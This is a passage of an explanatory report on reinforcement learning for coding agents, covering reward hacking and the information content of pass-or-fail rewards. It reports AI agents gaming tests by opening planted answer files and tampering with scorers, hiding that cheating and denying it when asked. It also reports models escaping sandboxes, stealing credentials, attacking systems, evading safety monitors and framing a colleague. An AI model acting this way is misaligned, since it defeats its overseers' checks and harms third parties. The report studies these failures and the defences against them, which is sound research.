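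Policy-gradient training can reinforce a trick only if the agent tries it. Each rewarded trick probably makes similar ones more likely, and the researchers encouraged this by ordering the environments to help exploration. Even so, in some new environments the trained models tried their first idea and gave up when it failed, although a little more searching would have turned up a trick that worked.

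### How often current agents cheat

Two recent studies of finished models define cheating differently. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests in each of the 89 tasks of an improved version of Terminal Bench. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files, so no human or model had to judge the agent's intentions. The study tested five agents under five levels of warning.

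| Share of runs that accessed the planted files | No warning | "Avoid hacking" | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

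Roth and colleagues call these rates a lower bound because the software misses any exploit they didn't plant. But the first column may also include some fairly innocent behaviour. The notice in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, reported this and offered to redo the work without them. By contrast, Gemini copied the reference solution in another run after being warned about leaks.

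The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, uses a broader definition of cheating. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That may satisfy an automatic check on disk space, but it looks more like a harmful side effect than an attack on the verifier.

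The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. The estimates are quite uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance.

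A model's hacking rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by special-casing. The four models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none exceeded 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked the most on the planted files but the least on ImpossibleBench.

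The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its chess ability in an environment that contained a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed doing so in its final messages. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as requiring the model to rely on its own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts and lost every game. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent cheating comes from ambiguous tasks. Ambiguity doesn't explain as easily why Astra failed to disclose its use of the engine.

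In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked, so asking an agent whether it cheated can't replace checking what it did.

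### What else a model may learn from cheating

Cheating might teach a model a few narrow tricks, a general tendency to do whatever earns a high score, or a broader willingness to behave badly. When narrow training of this kind produces harmful behaviour in unrelated situations, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

The best-known evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom describe its design and repeat the experiment with other models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents about them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training,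 where the tests could be fooled. The model could end the program before the tests ran, make every comparison come out as equal, or alter the test report.

After the model learned to hack, the researchers gave it six evaluations that had little to do with passing coding tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals, and sabotaged safety research. Three countermeasures helped: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable.

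The documents and prompts made the experiment somewhat artificial. Anthropic's larger August 2026 experiment was closer to an ordinary training run. Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments it already knew were exploitable. It considers the experiment a plausible picture of what might have happened without its usual efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

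The trained model did serious harm in simulations when doing so could raise its score. During cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous advice about biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. Before the training that taught it to hack, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

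Yet the model appeared aligned in evaluations where it had no clear grader to satisfy and nothing to gain from misconduct. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or efforts to gain reward beyond the current attempt. The model's written reasoning repeatedly mentioned the grader and the score. It had apparently learned to pursue success by almost any means, without adopting the wider hostile aims often associated with misalignment. Such behavior is hard to detect because ordinary alignment tests seldom offer the model a score to gain.

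Anthropic based some simulations on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training plausibly contributes to such incidents. Its experiment shows that hacking can lead one model to behave this way, but it can't establish why another company's agents did.

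### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

A model is reward-seeking if it chooses actions based on what it predicts its grader will reward. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can hack by repeating a memorised trick without predicting anything about the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it predicts that good behaviour will score best.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure the tendency. They make two copies of a model and train each on synthetic documents about the preferences of a grader and some other authority. One copy reads that the grader rewards a certain coding style, such as a compact form of loop called a comprehension, and that the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy reads the reverse. The measure is

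grader gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate of the style when the grader rewards its opposite.

The gap would be 100 points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the developer. Setting the grader against the developer helps rule out the possibility that the documents just made one style more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of a model from a single OpenAI training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while how much the model followed other authorities changed much less. The late version was also much more willing to break a promise to a supervisor if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray line of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, the model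 answered 4.

They also tested the two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. The gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120b, but changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned the hacking less strongly. So at least one model that learned to hack in coding environments also became much more responsive to what it believed the grader would reward, even on a harmless style choice.

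### Replications that disagree

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, on competitive programming problems with the same three kinds of exploit. The models hacked fairly consistently, but they showed wider misconduct less consistently. When the shortcuts were described only in the prompt, the most affected models had average misalignment scores of about 4% to 6%. The score reached 12.8% in one run that used synthetic documents instead.

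A single scenario accounts for most of that higher figure. The model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for an offence, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. It framed the colleague in 65% of trials in that run, but misbehaved in fewer than 6% of trials on the three other tests with reported scores. The institute also used a stricter grader than Anthropic's, because the original judges sometimes classed confused or garbled answers as misaligned. Directly comparing the two groups' percentages would therefore be misleading.

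In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only hacks could pass. The prompt described the hacks. Runs that learned to hack did so in nearly 100% of attempts within 24 updates, and their misalignment scores rose at the same time. Misalignment scores did not rise in models trained on a repaired version of the environment.

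Redwood Research trained models that learned to hack without becoming severely misaligned. It ran the six Anthropic evaluations on both trained models, and the scores were close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one scenario both before and after training. Conversations with the models and a broader automated audit revealed nothing alarming either. The trained GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" while working on a task, but it didn't do so in situations with no reward to gain.

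| Experiment | Models | How the model learned of the shortcuts | Misconduct beyond the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude | Prompts or documents | Broad |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompts, documents or both | Patchy, mostly in two scenarios |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, in some runs also documents | Clear increase on average |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Own exploration | Almost none without a reward to gain |
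| Anthropic, 2026 | Opus-sized Claude | Training in 80 exploitable environments | Severe where a grader was present |

EleutherAI's Qwen models hardly learned to hack, so they provide no evidence about what hacking leads to. Emergent misalignment may be harder to produce than published work suggests, since some researchers say that failed attempts were never written up.

### Which differences could explain the disagreement

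Separating evaluations that offer a reward from those that don't resolves part of the disagreement. Anthropic's 2026 model behaved very badly in the first kind and well in the second. Redwood's models also sought reward more than before when the score was easy to identify, and otherwise behaved normally. The conduct differed greatly in seriousness between the two results, but it appeared in the same kind of setting. The results look inconsistent mainly if "misalignment" means a bad character in every setting.

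This doesn't account for Anthropic's 2025 model, which misbehaved in several unrelated situations. Synthetic documents may have contributed by teaching the model that cheating belongs with other kinds of misconduct, so that learning to cheat brought out the rest. Jose and Stastny provide the best evidence, because they compared models with and without documents in the same environment. The hacking models without documents scored 0.25 to 0.36, and those with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, even though the documents described hacking as acceptable. The document-trained models started with higher scores on one test, but the difference remained after the researchers excluded that test.

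Documents can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic also found misalignment when it described the hacks only in the prompt. The documents' effect is also hard to predict. Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which merely discuss reward hacking can make a model do it either more often or less often.

The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS and Kimi can become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, but Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude may associate cheating more strongly with being a bad assistant, or may have a more consistent character for the training to alter. No one has tested either explanation directly yet, which would require training Claude and an open model in the same environments with the same prompts.

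The variety of shortcuts is a less convincing explanation. Golechha and colleagues suspected that their models had memorised three tricks, and that a wider range would teach a more general tendency to cheat and so cause more misalignment. Redwood used a wider range and found less misalignment, but Anthropic's 80 environments, which were presumably also varied, produced the most serious misbehaviour. The models also differed in size, amount of training and capability, so variety alone explains little.

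Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from its original probabilities, and this may have hidden some of the effect. Golechha and colleagues found in two comparisons that a larger penalty led models to reason as if they were solving the problem honestly and then hack anyway. They suspect that a model which never states that it is cheating is less likely to generalise from it. Redwood used no such penalty and still saw almost no broad misalignment, so the penalty can't explain its result.

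### Repairing environments and reviewing attempts

Removing the shortcut is the most direct remedy, and it prevented both the hacking and the misalignment in Jose and Stastny's experiments. But they knew about every exploit because they had built the environment themselves. Developers of ordinary environments have to find the exploits first, and fixing one may leave others in place. In a single task from the audit of command-line benchmarks, agents could fool the verifier with fake packages, processes or programs. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* therefore recommends searching for exploits again after every repair and checking that honest solutions still pass.

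Developers can also review attempts during training and withhold the reward when the agent cheats. When Wang and colleagues added a monitor to their bug-fixing agent, passing attempts with a detected shortcut almost disappeared. But a hack that such a monitor misses still earns full reward, so the agent can learn to use it more often. Reviewers who read only the model's reasoning would also miss cases where the reasoning sounds honest but the code contains a cheat.

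Filtering on the final result can leave cheating examples in. Khalifa and colleagues kept only the o4-mini solutions that passed the check, and the cheating examples remained because they had passed.

When agents share their work, rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions and were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 33% when there were no submissions to see to 94% after they saw an accepted cheat. Labelling the cheat as rejected offered little protection, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating spread through what the agents read, without any change to their weights, but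 the result suggests that teams training agents together should remove rejected hacks from shared records instead of only marking them as failures.

### Instructions and inoculation

Clear instructions substantially reduce hacking by finished models. Across the four models other than Gemini in the planted-file test, a general request not to hack cut the average hacking rate from 33% to 18%, and a warning about an information leak cut it to 4%. The general request is the realistic case, because a developer who knew about the leak would close it. Models can also read specific prohibitions narrowly. In one run, GLM-5.2 noted that it wasn't allowed to read the files and considered whether it could still run them.

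Instructions are much weaker when training rewards the opposite behaviour. Golechha and colleagues described the shortcuts to their models and asked the models not to use them, but in most settings the models learned to use them anyway. When Redwood added a severe warning against hacking partway through training, the hacking rate dropped briefly and then recovered, and the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning. An instruction changes how likely the agent is to try the shortcut, but each time a violation is rewarded, the agent becomes more likely to ignore the instruction.

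In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that it may satisfy the verifier without doing the task, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. This is meant to stop reward hacking from spreading into other misconduct, though the hacking itself may well increase during training.

Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models hacked as they had been trained to, but had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. Synthetic documents with the same message failed, even though the models endorsed that message when questioned. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that inoculation was the most reliable countermeasure they tried.

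The UK replication is the main evidence against the method. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the worst results in two scenarios came from versions that permitted hacking. But they trained only one model per version and used a KL penalty that they later associated with less misalignment, so there was probably little misalignment for inoculation to prevent. Jose and Stastny's result deserves more weight because they ran five training runs per condition and started from a clear effect, although they also used a single model and short training runs.

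Even successful inoculation doesn't fix the reward. The agent still spends its attempts on the shortcut, so it gets little of the practice it will need at the task when the shortcut isn't available. Developers therefore have reason to keep fixing the exploitable environments and removing the cheating attempts they find, and to use inoculation for the hacks they miss.

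## How much information does one outcome carry?

An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens while attempting to fix the moto bug, and the verifier scores the whole attempt as 1 or 0. That score can carry at most one bit of information. Some researchers conclude that outcome training is extremely wasteful compared with pre-training. Others reply that the little information an outcome provides is the information that matters.

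### Bits in a pass or a fail

A bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. More generally, learning that an event of probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits. An event with a probability of 50% provides 1 bit, one with 25% provides 2 bits, and a certain event provides none.

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p. A pass then provides −log₂ p bits and a fail provides −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

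H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is the entropy of the outcome, H(p). On average, no training algorithm can extract more than H(p) bits per attempt from a pass-or-fail reward. Pre-training and imitation instead show the model the right answer. If only one answer is right and the model would have given it with probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits.

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
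|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At a pass rate of 1%, the right answer provides about 80 times as much information as the outcome. The outcome can never provide more information about the task than the right answer does, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether a given attempt matches it. At pass rates above 50%, H(p) is larger than the information in the right answer, but part of H(p) only reflects chance in which answer the model happened to give.

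### Ord's comparison with pre-training

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two kinds of training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model accounts for how common each token is. Late in pre-training, the next token is fairly predictable from the preceding text, but Ord estimates that it still provides about 3 bits.

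As a rough check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's weights, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. This is weak support, because the weights may hold less information than their storage allows.

With outcome training, the model gets at most one bit of information from each complete attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem and a later version used 23,000, so Ord puts long reasoning at under 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For agents, he considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, half of which OpenAI's o3 solved with a budget of 16 million tokens per task, read and written. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per task, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. By these figures, late pre-training provides around three million times as much information per token.

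The million-token figure is a guess about the hardest tasks of 2025, and some coding agents train on much shorter attempts. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-weight model in three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. In one harness, the average response grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens during training, which widened the per-token gap to pre-training from about 130,000-fold to 270,000-fold. These ratios assume that every token takes the same computing time. Generating tokens one at a time uses processors less efficiently than reading finished text, so the gap per hour of computing is probably wider.

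Ord adds several caveats. The model may learn less than the ceiling from either kind of training. A graded reward can provide more than one bit; for example, a score with eleven equally likely levels would provide about 3.5 bits. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty internet comment matters far less than whether a task succeeded.

Ord's main hypothesis is that models trained increasingly on outcomes will keep improving at the tasks they practise but will show fewer unplanned abilities in other areas. DeepMind's game-playing programs reached superhuman level at one game but usually couldn't use what they had learned in another, whereas pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose.

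The entropy calculation alone doesn't establish this, because it measures the amount of information in an outcome but not its content. Developers choose the training tasks, and a narrow set could produce narrow improvement however informative each attempt was. Du and colleagues report one case of poor transfer. On the same benchmark, the coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev scored 3.4 points above its starting model in the Claude Code harness but 0.4 points below it in the OpenHands harness. However, it gained 4.2 points in a third harness, and its training included imitation, so sparse rewards may not be the cause of the poor transfer.

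Evidence on how much computation scaling requires is also hard to interpret. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* that matching the gain from 100 times more computation when running a model takes 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. Sparse information may contribute to this, but so may longer attempts. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of updates so far, 100 times the computation allows only about 10 times as many updates.

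### Low pass rates

A pass or fail carries at most one bit per attempt, and a weak model gets much less. Suppose a fix requires one particular token out of 100,000, and the model doesn't know which. Seeing the token provides 16.6 bits. A failed attempt rules out only the token tried, so the model may need tens of thousands of guesses. A toy experiment on a personal blog, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, found a similar pattern. A learner that saw the right labels needed two attempts, while one that saw only pass or fail needed a number that grew as n^0.89, almost in proportion to the problem size n.

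Much of the training may also happen while the pass rate is low. If every tenfold rise in the pass rate took the same amount of computation, reaching 1% would take three quarters of the computation needed to go from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. That assumption is doubtful, because under the scaling laws of pre-training, each equal proportional reduction in the model's error multiplies the total computation by the same factor, so later reductions take more computation than earlier ones.

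A low pass rate also makes updates noisy. In the earlier one-weight example, the slope of the pass rate is p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 1%, with that rate as the baseline, a fail adds almost nothing to the estimate of the slope, while a pass adds about 100 times the true slope. Averaging over about 100 attempts reduces the typical error to the size of the slope, and at a pass rate of 0.1% this takes about 1,000 attempts. A batch with no passes barely changes the weights, while a batch with one or two can change them sharply, in a direction that depends on which attempts happened to pass.

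### Choosing tasks by pass rate

These calculations favour tasks that the model solves about half the time. Between pass rates of 25% and 75%, the ceiling is at least 0.81 bits per attempt. A curriculum can keep the model in this range by introducing harder tasks as it improves. Self-play does so automatically, because a model that competes against a copy of itself wins about half its games. (Systems such as AlphaZero also learned from a search at every move, so even odds were only part of the reason for their success.)

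Agent developers often run a model on each candidate task before training. *ProgAgent* (2026) keeps tasks that the model passes at least once in eight attempts but less than 80% of the time. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, chooses tasks with varied outcomes because each attempt uses a lot of resources.

Du and colleagues tested such screening. A model attempted each task in a large pool four times, and it never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. The researchers then trained on four sets of 951 tasks. When they used tasks that the model had solved one to three times, the average held-out score was 67.1% after the early phase of training. Training on a random sample of the unscreened pool brought no improvement.

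The two halves of the chosen range averaged 67.0% and 64.0%. Entropy doesn't predict this difference, because H(p) is the same at 25% and 75%. But each set had only one run, so the difference may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues saw no clear benefit from dropping never-solved tasks, but such tasks made up only 15% of their original set, compared with nearly three quarters of Du and colleagues' pool. Screening probably helps most when a large share of the tasks are never solved. It can also take more attempts than a training run. Four attempts at each of the 21,681 tasks that had passed Du and colleagues' earlier checks come to about 87,000, while one of their main training runs used about 65,000 attempts. However, three runs shared the screened tasks.

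A good selection of tasks also goes out of date. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups in which all eight attempts passed or all eight failed rose from 44.7% in the first pass through the tasks to 51.4% in the last, because the model had mastered more of them. The right selection also depends on how the agent works. In *TreeFlex* (2026), two methods for running an agent were tried on the same 500 SWE-Gym tasks. One produced both successes and failures on 217 tasks and the other on 191, but only 158 tasks were in both sets.

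Dynamic sampling, used in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adjusts the selection during training. It runs more groups than needed, discards those with uniform rewards, and continues until the batch is full. A mathematics model that already used four other changes rose from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024 when this step was added.

Dynamic sampling makes each update more informative, but it doesn't increase the information per attempt, because the discarded attempts still run. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one usable group. Yu and colleagues found that training nevertheless converged sooner, since it needed fewer updates. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling hindered improvement after about 75 steps and substantially increased the compute needed.

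The filter also removes most groups from the hardest tasks, so the model trains less on tasks it can't yet solve reliably. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore allocates more attempts to hard tasks. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives rare successes on hard tasks a larger advantage.

Even a pass rate of 50% doesn't guarantee that a task teaches anything useful. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compares rules for choosing practice tasks for a coding agent. Favouring tasks near 50% worked better than favouring the hardest ones, but scored 1.60 points lower than choosing tasks whose training updates pointed in a similar direction to those for the target problems. The 50% rule often chose bugs in obscure parts of a library. The agent sometimes fixed these by luck, and a lucky pass carries as many bits as any other pass.

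### Where the first passes come from

If a model can't pass any of the available tasks, choosing among them doesn't help. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) analyses an idealised problem in which the best choice depends on a hidden quantity. In this problem, each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats, about 2.9 bits, of information about that quantity. A language model has already learned much of what it needs from text, so it has less to learn from the reward.

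In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this preparation matters. They took versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-weight model, from different points in its pre-training and trained each on artificial arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. After 3.9 trillion tokens, they raised it by 79.5 points, from a starting accuracy of 2.5%.

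At a pass rate of 2.5%, each attempt provides at most 0.17 bits, yet this was enough to start rapid learning. Early successes make further successes more likely, which makes later attempts more informative. The pass rate alone doesn't predict this progress, because two models can fail equally often while one is much closer to a method that works. Two versions of the model that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the starting scores used the model's most likely answers rather than its varied attempts.

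Developers can raise a model's pass rate before reinforcement learning through mid-training, a stage of more next-token prediction on data that resemble the target tasks. This is useful for agents because ordinary web text contains few records of someone calling tools and recovering from errors. The first 5 billion tokens of mid-training raised OLMo-2's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 2.5% to 13.5%. At 13.5%, the outcome of one attempt can carry at most 0.57 bits on average, more than three times the maximum at 2.5%.

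### Can a few bits be enough?

Although outcomes provide so little information, training on them can turn a strong model that barely manages a task into a reliable one within hundreds or thousands of updates, and sometimes brings clear gains within ten. One explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training concern details irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the reward concerns the goal itself. A model that already has the necessary skills may need only a few bits from the reward to start using them.

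Counting updates makes this look more efficient than it is. A DAPO batch contains 512 problems with 16 attempts each, so ten batches take 81,920 attempts. Even so, these attempts provide little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most one bit each, or about 0.7 megabytes in total. By the same calculation, each of Zhang and colleagues' runs on SWE-Gym provided at most 1.3 kilobytes.

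The AI company Thinking Machines tested whether storing so little information requires billions of weights. It trained small sets of added weights, called adapters, and left the original model unchanged. On mathematics problems, training an adapter with about 3 million weights on rewards worked as well as training a full model with 8 billion.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the trainable part of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when another group trained all the weights. Training 208 bits therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

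On school-level problems, training the 13 numbers with rewards raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training them by imitation raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes the model absorb every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not. With rewards, features that don't affect success tend to cancel out over many attempts.

These results support the idea that a few bits can bring out existing skills, but they may not apply beyond mathematics. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pre-training, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights for the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that training mainly changed the style of their answers, for instance by making them longer. This would also fit Ord's hypothesis, since a small change that brings out one skill doesn't add knowledge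 of many other subjects.

Improvement also doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. Mao and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which provide no information about which answers are correct. Four of eight runs that started from one early point in OLMo-2's mid-training still rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. From other points, the average effect was much smaller or negative, with the largest loss at 11.8 points. Training with random rewards can apparently strengthen a useful habit by chance. Researchers therefore need to compare against random rewards to measure how much the real reward contributed.

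### Imitating the model's own successes

Another argument for the value of these few bits is that reinforcement learning works better in practice than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. Imitation gives every token a target, so a count of bits per token seems to favor it heavily. According to the argument, it does worse because targets for irrelevant tokens drown out the useful signal.

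But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt passed. *sft v rl* (2025), a post on a personal blog, notes that filtering attempts for successes provides a roughly constant amount of information per attempt, however long it is.

The entropy formula makes this more precise. A success provides −log₂ p bits and takes 1/p attempts on average, so imitating successes provides at most −p log₂ p bits per attempt, which is the first term of H(p). The second term comes from failures, which the filter discards. At a pass rate of 50%, this leaves 0.5 of the available 1 bit, and at 90% it leaves 0.14 of 0.47. By this measure, imitating successes should provide less information than reinforcement learning, especially on tasks the model usually passes.

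The formula for the updates doesn't support the claim about irrelevant tokens either. For fresh attempts at a single task, the average imitation update is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate, so both methods move the weights in the same direction on average. But reinforcement learning has a baseline, which uses failures to reduce noise. If imitation does worse, two likely reasons are that it doesn't learn from failures and that it trains repeatedly on attempts from an older version of the model.

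### Which action made the difference?

The verifier reports only whether an attempt succeeded, but training has to change individual actions. Suppose exactly one of eighty actions decides the result. Identifying it takes log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3 bits. Each pass/fail outcome carries at most one bit, so this takes at least seven outcomes, even with perfectly planned experiments. If five actions matter, there are about 24 million possible sets of five, and identifying the right one takes at least 25 outcomes.

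Policy-gradient methods don't plan experiments like this. When all eighty actions share one advantage, the error from irrelevant actions averages out slowly, shrinking only with the square root of the number of attempts. The update is still very noisy even if the reward measures the goal perfectly. If the reward measures the goal imperfectly, as in the pandas task with the required warning, some of the bits concern the wording of a message instead of how to fix code.

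### What the ceiling leaves out

Because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, a model that needs a certain number of bits and can get them only from such rewards needs at least that many attempts, and many more when the pass rate is low. But the number of bits doesn't determine how much the agent improves. An update of 208 bits greatly improved a model's mathematics, while 208 attempts at guessing a random 208-bit password would be useless.

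The limit also applies only to the reward. The tools' responses can carry far more information, although standard training masks them out of the update. Suppose a hidden test requires a 15-token error message, and each token carries 3 bits, Ord's estimate for ordinary text. The message contains 45 bits, so an agent that guesses would get it right about once in 35 trillion attempts. A single line of test output showing the expected message would provide all 45 bits. The agent in the moto task never saw such a line, but one sentence added to the bug report served the same purpose.

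## How many attempts does training take, and which tasks does that rule out?

The SWE-Gym runs by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, are an example of small-scale training. Each run took 10,240 attempts over 80 updates and used 168 to 401 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 1 to 2.4 GPU-minutes per attempt. This is practical because bug fixes are short and each attempt runs in a disposable copy of the repository, two properties that few other kinds of work share.

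### Budgets and gains in published runs

An early open example is DeepSWE, a coding agent that Agentica and Together AI released in July 2025. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on about 4,500 tasks for six days on 64 GPUs, or roughly 9,200 GPU-hours, and it resolved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on the first try. In the Arctic-SWE project of 2026, Liu and colleagues started with a 4-billion-weight model that already resolved 47.4% and trained it to reach 65.0% on one machine with eight GPUs. A good part of the progress since 2025 therefore came from better starting models.

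In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on 2,115 tasks with unusually long reference fixes. They compared plain GRPO with their own method, which saves the state of the agent's computer after every turn so that new attempts can start partway through old ones.

| Run | Model size (billion weights) | Tasks | Tasks × attempts per update | Total attempts | Computation | Held-out result |
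|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, audited tasks | 9 | 512 | 16 × 8 | 10,240 | 168–401 GPU-hours | 57.2% → 62.6% (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Liu and colleagues, Arctic-SWE | 4 | 7,500 | 16 × 8 | about 32,000 | one 8-GPU machine | 47.4% → 65.0% (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Liu and colleagues, Arctic-SWE | 9 | 7,500 | 16 × 8 | about 70,000 | one 8-GPU machine | 56.2% → 65.7% (SWE-bench Verified) |
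| Liu and colleagues, plain GRPO | 27 | 2,115 | 32 × 8 | 256 per update | 30 GPU-hours per update | 62.7% → 74.5% (SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard) |
| Liu and colleagues, SPROUT | 27 | 2,115 | 32 × 8 | 256 per update | 18 GPU-hours per update | 62.7% → 84.3% (SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard) |

In Arctic-SWE, the smaller model reached its best score after 250 updates and the larger after 550. The totals are these counts multiplied by 128 attempts per update, and they exclude attempts that the system started and then discarded. The scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used SWE-bench Verified to choose the best version of each model. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, which they reserved for the final test, the smaller model rose from 25.0% to 38.3%.

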